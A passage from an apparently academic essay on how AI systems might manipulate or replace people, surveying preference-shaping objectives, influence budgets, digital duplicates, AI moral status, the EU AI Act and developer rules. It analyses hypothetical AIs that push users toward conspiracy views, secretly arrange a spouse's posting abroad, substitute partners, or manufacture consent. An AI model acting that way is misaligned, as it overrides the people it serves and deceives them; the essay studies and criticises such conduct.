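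The argument is strongest when applied to a servant who wants only to serve. Bales accepts that an AI with a broad range of desires could serve people to some extent and still be autonomous. Labradors enjoy fetching, as their breeders intended, but they also want many things that are no use to their owners. So a system that gave Tess friends, ambitions and strong opinions might avoid most of this criticism, even if it chose her temperament to please Martin.

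Bales asks whether anyone should make such a person, not how to treat her once she exists. If creating her was wrong, that would not reduce what people owe her. If Tess is a person, she may leave Martin whenever she likes, and neither he nor the system can object that this defeats her purpose.

### Choosing children's traits

Parents who can select a child's traits face a similar question. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel describes an infertile couple who advertised in Ivy League student newspapers for an egg donor. They offered $50,000 to a woman who was five feet ten inches tall and athletic, with high test scores and no major family medical problems. The advertisement provoked no public outcry, although the couple were specifying a child much as a system might specify Tess.

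Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that people whose parents had designed their genes might be unable to see their lives as entirely their own. A daughter can argue with her parents about how they raised her, and may eventually free herself from their influence, but she can't argue with a decision they built into her body before she was born. Habermas also thought this would damage equality between people, because the designer and the designed could never change places. He accepted genetic changes that prevented serious illness, since parents can presume that the child would agree to them.

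Petersen's reply applies here too. A child whose genes come from chance did not choose them either. Sandel agrees, so he doesn't base his own case on autonomy. Habermas could answer that parents, unlike chance, choose genes for a purpose. If a girl's parents chose her genes for music and she hates the piano, she has to live with having defeated that purpose. But many musicians' children disappoint their parents even though nobody chose their genes, and most find a way to do as they please.

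Sandel objects to the parents' attitude. He thinks parents should have what the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden", a readiness to welcome qualities in a child that they didn't choose. In his view, parents who select a child's qualities are trying to master something they should accept as a gift. He doesn't object to curing a sick child, and he also criticises parents who push their children too hard by ordinary means.

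This is close to Chomanski's complaint about manipulativeness, and it explains why a fully independent Tess might still trouble us. Martin did not have to accept anything about her that he had not already wanted. However, a fault in someone's attitude doesn't settle whether their act is wrong. A vain couple could choose a donor for her height and then become devoted parents to a short daughter. Sandel's worry would apply to their choice of donor, but the daughter would have no reason to feel they had failed her.

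Some parents choose a child partly for somebody else's benefit. Adam Nash was born in Colorado in 2000 after his parents selected an embryo whose tissue matched his sister Molly's. Molly had a fatal blood disease, and doctors treated her with blood from Adam's umbilical cord. His case differs from Tess's because his parents chose him for his tissue type, not his desires. He could grow up indifferent to medicine, or even to Molly, without failing at anything he was made for, because he had already helped her at birth.

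### Copies of the living and the dead

An easier way to fill someone's place is to copy part of what they do. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues use the term "digital duplicates" for AI models that emulate real people, including aspects of their psychology, values and way of communicating. A model trained on Clare's messages might tease Martin much as she does.

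Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* introduces a principle that John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024. On their view, making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- The person it copies has given informed consent to its creation and continued use.
- It has at least some positive value.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
- Someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
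- The situation does not call for the person's real presence.

If Clare agreed that a duplicate could remind Martin when to water her tomatoes, the arrangement would probably pass. If the system secretly had the duplicate answer his messages while she was at work, the arrangement would fail at least the conditions on consent and transparency. A couple may reasonably have a duplicate write a shopping list, but it would not be reasonable to have it make an apology for one of them. The hardest case is if Clare and Martin both agree that the duplicate should keep him company every evening. The answer then depends on whether a marriage requires her presence, which the principle leaves for others to decide.

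The five conditions are meant for duplicates that have no experiences, so they don't cover what anyone owes to the duplicate. If a copy of Clare were conscious, Clare's consent would not be enough. The copy might love Martin, remember a wedding she never attended, and then learn that she existed only to stand in for Clare until Clare came home.

A duplicate of someone who has died can't take time away from them, but they can no longer correct it. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) cites several accounts of people who have used such duplicates, including Joshua Barbeau, who talked to a chatbot imitating his dead fiancée. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which the person whose data the system uses should have agreed while alive and the survivor should agree to the conversations.

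*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) explains why the first consent may not be enough. A simulation can misrepresent the dead because they left too few messages, or because a therapist has a reason to alter it, such as removing an abusive parent's hostile language to help a patient forgive. The patient is then reconciled with a gentler parent than the one who died, which combines substitution with editing. That may be justified in supervised therapy, which aims to help the patient rather than to produce a faithful copy. But a company selling such simulations for daily use would have a commercial reason to make every dead parent gentle, and the survivors could gradually forget what the people they were mourning were like.

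### Shaping an AI's desires

Chomanski thinks a programmer who makes a servant does not override its mind, because there is nothing yet to override. To support this, Chomanski describes a professor who wants an intellectual heir. If the professor persuades a gifted student to become a philosopher by concealing the other careers open to her, he acts wrongly, but locking him up would be excessive. Slipping a mind-control pill into her water would be much worse, because it would override capacities she had developed without him. Chomanski compares making a servant to the professor instilling his values in a new student who has no career plans.

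The comparison may not fit AI systems that learn. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it to act as a helpful assistant. If a mind with desires existed after the early training, the later training would change that mind, which is closer to the pill. That possibility also weakens Petersen's claim that there is nobody to harm, because the claim is true only of desires the servant has from the start. Bales notes that changing an AI's desires during training might amount to brainwashing, but does not pursue the point.

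*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses this difficulty using an imaginary AI called Emma. Her maker, OpenMind, considers shaping her values so that she welcomes treatment that would ordinarily wrong her. Even if it is permissible to create a willing servant with the Person-o-Matic, OpenMind can't create Emma that way, because she can't wholeheartedly endorse her servitude from the beginning. Shaping her values might therefore wrong her by denying her self-respect and enough opportunity to form values of her own. The paper also argues that creating copies of Emma just to test whether she is aligned would be wrong, even if the copies wanted above all to serve that purpose.

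This matters only if some AI system can be wronged. Petersen wrote in 2016 that the sex robots of the time were just machines, and Bales wrote in 2024 that many people find it unlikely that current AIs matter morally. In 2023, a group including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long assessed AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. AI systems have changed a great deal in the three years since.

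Others think existing systems may qualify. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents built on language models plausibly have beliefs and desires, and so can fare well or badly according to several leading theories of well-being. Kyle Fish, who studies the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was perhaps a 15% chance that Claude or another current system was conscious. That year Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that there was no evidence of consciousness in present systems, and urged developers not to build ones that seem conscious.

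In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) describes the serious risks of this uncertainty. If people treat such systems as persons, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests, but if they don't, they may gravely wrong beings who deserve better. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend not creating systems whose moral status is unclear.

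If Schwitzgebel is right about Klara, making every AI want to serve would be the worst choice for any system that turned out to be a person. Developers may still be tempted to do this to escape the dilemma, because an AI's moral status would then seem to make no practical difference. Making AIs this way would also destroy some of the evidence about their moral status, because a system trained to enjoy its work would report that it was happy whether or not it could feel happiness.

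## What rules would stop a system from reshaping people?

Developers can try to limit how an AI system affects people's preferences by changing the measure it maximises, restricting how it may maximise that measure, or training it to meet the standards of a role. Governments can also ban some kinds of influence. Most of these proposals address altering people, so they may do little to prevent a system from replacing them, which need not change anyone's preferences.

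### Eight measures

When a system was judged by the sum of the scores people give at each moment, it was rewarded for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare that measure with seven others. They work out the best policy under each for several small examples, including Bob, who starts with his original outlook, and Derek, who longs to be a poet.

| Measure | What the system maximises | Main weakness | Pushes Bob? | Pushes Derek? |
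|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current evaluations | The scores people give each step at the time | Rewards creating people who give higher scores | Yes | No |
| Final evaluations | The scores the person at the end gives every step | Ignores all the person's earlier views | Yes | Yes |
| Initial evaluations | The scores the person at the start would give every step | Can lock in old views, or make people miserable for the sake of an old wish | No | Yes |
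| Naturally shifting evaluations | The scores people would have given had the system done nothing | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still push them off it | No | Yes |
| No-influence constraint | Current evaluations, without changing the course of anyone's views | Excludes good teaching, and often permits only inaction | No | No |
| Short horizon | The score for the next step | Misses slow harms and makes the system less capable | No | Yes |
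| Privileged evaluation | The scores of one version of the person, whom the designer treats as correct | Somebody has to pick the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unanimous improvement | A policy that every version of the person likes at least as well as inaction | Often permits only inaction | No | No |

Developers already use methods close to some of these rules. For example, developers who learn a model of someone's preferences once and then train a system on it for a long time are roughly maximising the person's initial evaluations.

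### The reluctant poet

Derek, an example from Parfit, longs to live as a poet but would dislike that life. He never starts, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Suppose that beforehand he would score each step of a poet's life at 10 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. Once he lives as a poet, he scores each step of that life at −10.

Ten steps of poetry are then worth 100 by Derek's initial views and −100 by the views he holds while living through them. A system that maximises initial evaluations counts only the 100, so it keeps encouraging him even when he wants to stop. The life he wished for changes his views even if the system doesn't try to, and the system ignores the new ones. A designer might have expected this measure to be safe, because the system gains nothing from a change in Derek's views.

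Using naturally shifting evaluations doesn't help, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had done nothing. A short horizon doesn't help either, since the next step towards poetry looks good to him now. If the system uses his final evaluations, it does best by keeping him writing until the last step and then stopping its encouragement. In the model, Derek then gives up poetry and regains his ambition, so he ends up approving of everything he endured while he lacked it.

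One could argue in the assistant's defence that some people knowingly choose a hard vocation, and that Derek's ambition may matter more than his comfort. A good friend might well encourage him through a bad year, but would stop if he kept asking them to.

A system scored by current evaluations leaves Derek alone, because it would lose 10 points for every step he spent as a poet, but the same measure led to Bob's ruin. Only the no-influence constraint and unanimous improvement protect both men without relying on a designer to pick the right version of each, and in these two examples they do so by making the system do nothing.

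### A veto for every version

Carroll and colleagues designed the unanimous improvement rule, which they call ParetoUD, to allow influence when it is clearly good. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that a person in condition θ would expect from policy π. The system may use a policy only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't make better for any version of the person without making it worse for another version.

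Any policy other than inaction needs the agreement of every version of the person. Even one push leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so it fails the test. The altered Bob hates inaction, but his objection has no effect because inaction is the standard of comparison and always passes. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so her AI trainer is never allowed to nudge her to exercise.

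The versions with a veto include people who have never existed. If a system could turn Bob into a man who hated doctors, that possible man could veto medical treatment for the actual Bob. The more ways a system can change people, the less this rule is likely to let it do for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. That seems sensible for a news feed but less so for a tutor, since almost any lesson might displease some possible version of a pupil.

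The rule can also permit influence that looks bad. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, a man always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two, so he drinks one. The system can raise his target to three by making him more anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. He used to score his days at −1 and now scores them at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The rule still permits the plan, because every version of him, including the anxious one, would rather he drank two units than one.

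The model describes one person, but a designer could extend the rule to couples. The rule would then protect Martin and Clare from substitution, since the system couldn't separate them if any version of either preferred to stay together.

The no-influence constraint is less reliable. It compares Martin's state of mind, including his emotions, with what it would have been without the system. The exchange would break the constraint if he grieved for Clare, but not if Tess suited him so well that his wishes and feelings stayed as they would have been. The constraint also needs a rule for people like Nora, who would no longer have a state of mind to compare.

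### Asking people how they want to change

None of these measures lets people say directly which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in their model a person can rate what happens but not a change from one outlook to another. Diana, for example, may want to become a person who likes exercise, while Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist.

Franklin and colleagues describe two kinds of preference that a system could consult. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, and preference-change preferences are about how one acquires them. Martin might want to enjoy Clare's company more, and also want this to come from talking to her rather than from photographs his assistant secretly chose.

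Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender needs this information because the cause of a change in someone's tastes doesn't show whether the change was welcome. They criticise an earlier proposal by Carroll and three co-authors to penalise recommenders for unnatural shifts. That proposal treated a shift as natural if the user would also have changed that way after seeing a random selection of items, a test that has little to do with what the user wants to become.

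Franklin and colleagues also sort tastes by whether people approve of having them. Someone can enjoy a film and be glad of it, or enjoy it as a guilty pleasure. They can also dislike exercise and wish they didn't, or be proud of disliking something. But a guilty pleasure shouldn't be treated as a request for change, because the person may not want to lose it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

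A system could learn such things by showing people its guesses. If it had concluded from one evening's viewing that someone loved 1970s musicals, they could say this wasn't really their taste. The assistant could tell Derek that he would probably hate being a poet, let him decide, and ask him again later.

Where people's preferences conflict, a designer might use the ones they would have after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues object that choosing those conditions already takes a side, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

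A system could still use the loophole of changing people's meta-preferences first, though Ashton and Franklin think these are fairly stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness can change deeper wishes, and perhaps a persistent system could too. A developer could close the loophole by recording people's meta-preferences before the system started and holding it to the record. But then a teenager's idea of a good character would still bind the system when she was forty, which is the same problem that initial evaluations have. It would be better to have someone the system couldn't influence update the record from time to time, though this might be hard to arrange if everyone talked to such systems every day.

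Meta-preferences don't protect people from substitution. Martin's wish to keep his mind as it is doesn't count against a plan to post Clare abroad. He may also want nobody to interfere with his marriage, but that is an ordinary preference about the world, and an optimiser would weigh it against everyone else's preferences.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat meta-preferences as limits on which policies a system may use. One of these limits is a budget for influence. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy, and π₀ a baseline policy to compare it with. The system's influence at time t is the distance, d, between the preferences that the person would be expected to have under the two policies:

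Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

A policy is admissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Here B is the total budget and δ_max is the limit at each step.

Suppose each step is a month, B is 12 and δ_max is 1, and without the system Martin would go on wanting two evenings a week with Clare. A series of small edits, each with his consent, could otherwise take him from two evenings to seven. The limit δ_max stops the series at three, because it measures from the baseline, not from his preference after the last edit. If he then stays at three, the shift uses one point of the budget B each month, so the budget runs out after a year.

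The budget therefore limits lasting changes more strictly than temporary ones. This is reasonable for an edit that Martin might regret, but it also counts against a tutor who gives a child a lifelong love of reading. Kanwal and Tran would use a different baseline for education, such as what a human tutor would have done.

The formula's δ_max is meant to limit how fast a system may change someone, but it instead limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. Martin could go from two evenings to three overnight or over a year, and either would pass. Limiting the speed would require a cap on the change from one step to the next.

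The distance is also measured between expected preferences, so opposite effects can cancel out. A policy equally likely to raise or lower the number of evenings Martin wants by two would count as having no influence. It would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of every course his views might take.

A budget measures the size of a change and not its method, so an honest argument that moves Martin by half an evening uses as much of the budget as a hidden nudge that does the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. A system should not create too much conflict between people's short-term wants and their deeper values, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. People should also not regret the outcome much later. A system can reduce regret by changing the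 person who would feel it, which is also the weakness of final evaluations, but the budget limits how far it can go.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance, which baseline to use and how large the limits should be. They concede that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone heading towards addiction. The budget has an advantage over rules against pushing people towards new views because it also counts holding people back. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant pulls its user back towards old values, and that would count against the budget.

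However, exchanging Clare for Tess might use none of the budget if Tess suited the wishes Martin already had. A budget that restricted editing could make substitution more attractive, just as a ban on editing did for Yudkowsky's AI. A designer could respond by including people's relationships in the distance measure. If Clare left for a job she wanted, this would use none of the budget, because she would have left under the baseline too, but a posting that the system had arranged would count. Any budget above zero would still allow some exchanges, though, and Martin would find little comfort in knowing that his was within the limit.

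### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with the standards of a role, and they suggest several standards for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what people want, or that what they want in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision rather than trying to optimise their life. It lets people's values develop through reflection and exploration, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's values, so if an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might refuse to help and try to calm the user.

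They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether each reply is helpful, harmless and truthful. Their ratings are then evidence of how well a reply meets a standard, not the system's ultimate goal. This account fits trained raters following instructions better than ordinary users, who rated flattering replies higher in the experiments on quarrels.

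The standards also rely on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone's values, so the disagreements about autonomy apply to them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards. They also prefer many systems with limited roles to one system that optimises everyone's preferences, which they think would be impractical and risk concentrating immense power.

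This approach deals with substitution better than all the others except the rule that gives everyone a veto. Clare's wishes matter even if Martin is the user, and a decent assistant would not have her posted abroad just to make his evenings more pleasant. But this protection depends on how the role is defined. A company could define a companion's role so that the companion succeeds whenever its user prefers it to other people. There is also no familiar role for a system that arranges whole populations. The nearest is probably government, and people expect governments to answer to voters and courts.

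### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices outright. In the text that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, paragraph 1(a) applies to an AI system if it meets four conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
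- It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The draft that Franklin and colleagues discussed in 2022 mentioned only subliminal techniques. The final version is broader, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters because a system can have an influence incentive its designers never intended.

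The harm condition excludes many of the cases that trouble philosophers. Martin's assistant influenced him secretly, but he and Clare both enjoy their evenings more, so a court would struggle to find significant harm. Ruth's sincere gladness would also make harm hard to prove. The ban could cover some forms of substitution, since harm to other people counts. If a chatbot deceived Martin into leaving Clare, her loss might be enough to meet the condition. But the ban wouldn't apply to a system that separated them openly.

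Much depends on how authorities apply these terms. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. The bans took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

Human rights law offers a protection that doesn't obviously depend on harm. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on the states that have joined it. These states may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but never what people think.

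*Freedom of religion or belief* (Shaheed, 2021) sets out what freedom of thought might involve. In this report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the subject, says that people need not reveal their thoughts, that nobody may punish them for their thoughts or impermissibly alter those thoughts, and that states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. Whether an alteration is permissible may depend on whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, and how unequal the two sides were in power. Ruth has a strong complaint by these standards, however content she is.

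It is less clear whether "thought" includes a longing to play the cello or a liking for one's wife. In the summary published with the report (United Nations, 2021), Shaheed encourages the UN's human rights bodies to clarify the scope of the right. The treaty also binds states, not companies, so a person altered by a company's system depends on a government to act.

Other human rights cover substitution, though freedom of thought doesn't. The same treaty prohibits arbitrary interference with the family and requires the free consent of both partners to a marriage. Yudkowsky's AI left Stephen's thoughts alone but took away his wife and daughter, so his best case would be under the right to family life. Nora could rely on the right to life. These rights were written for human beings, so it is uncertain whether they would protect Tess.

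UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices and methods that measure or alter nervous system activity, so it comes closest to addressing the direct edit. Under it, states should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require informed consent, and take special care with children, whose brains are still developing. It also addresses marketing to people while they sleep. But it is not legally binding, and it mostly doesn't cover chatbots that change people only by talking to them.

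### What developers promise

Developers also publish their own rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit their psychological weaknesses. As a rough test, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be unwilling to disclose, or that the person would be upset to discover. Martin's assistant would probably fail this test, which resembles Christman's test for whether a desire is one's own.

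Under the constitution, Claude may also let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, and when it gives emotional support, it should care about their having other sources of support. These rules mostly protect the person in the conversation. If a user asks for help manipulating a partner, Claude has to weigh the harm to the partner, whom it never hears from.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. It also tells them not to flatter users, and a section on real-world ties discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Unlike most of the rules here, that section addresses a mild form of substitution, in which an assistant takes the place of friends.

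Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but training may not produce that behaviour. The relationship advice that Sharma and colleagues found Claude giving fits badly with these rules. The companies can also rewrite their rules. Since the rules are mainly about how a model treats the people it talks to, they offer less guidance for a system that never talks to Clare and only advises her employer that she would do well abroad.

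### The 107 precautions

Yudkowsky's AI mostly kept to its 107 precautions and still did something that almost everyone hated.

A list of bans removes options without changing what the system optimises for. Suppose a million plans would score higher than leaving people alone, and people would refuse every one of them if asked. A list that excluded 99.9% of these plans would leave 1,000, and the system would choose whichever scored best. If the maker then banned separating men from women, the system would just move on to the next plan, perhaps one that sorted people by temperament. The maker would have to anticipate every such plan, but he built the system because it was better than he was at finding plans.

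The AI knew people's objections, but its goal gave them no weight, and the 90% rule counted them too late. A single rule requiring people's agreement beforehand would have excluded its plan and many others nobody had thought of.

A system that needs people's agreement has a reason to manufacture it by misleading them about the plan, making them more compliant, or replacing those who would refuse. Bans on lying and on tampering with minds help prevent this, because they protect people's ability to object to whatever the system proposes, including plans its makers never imagined. These bans work better alongside a requirement to ask for agreement than as a substitute for it.

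Someone must still decide whose objections count. If one person's objection could block any change, the system could do almost nothing. If the system decided by majority vote, the young man's six unhappy relatives would outvote him and his boyfriend. It seems better to give the decision about a relationship to the two people in it, so that Martin and Clare could each refuse a plan to separate them and Martin's employer could not demand one. This rule would not have helped Tess, because she couldn't object to the terms on which the system made her until she existed.
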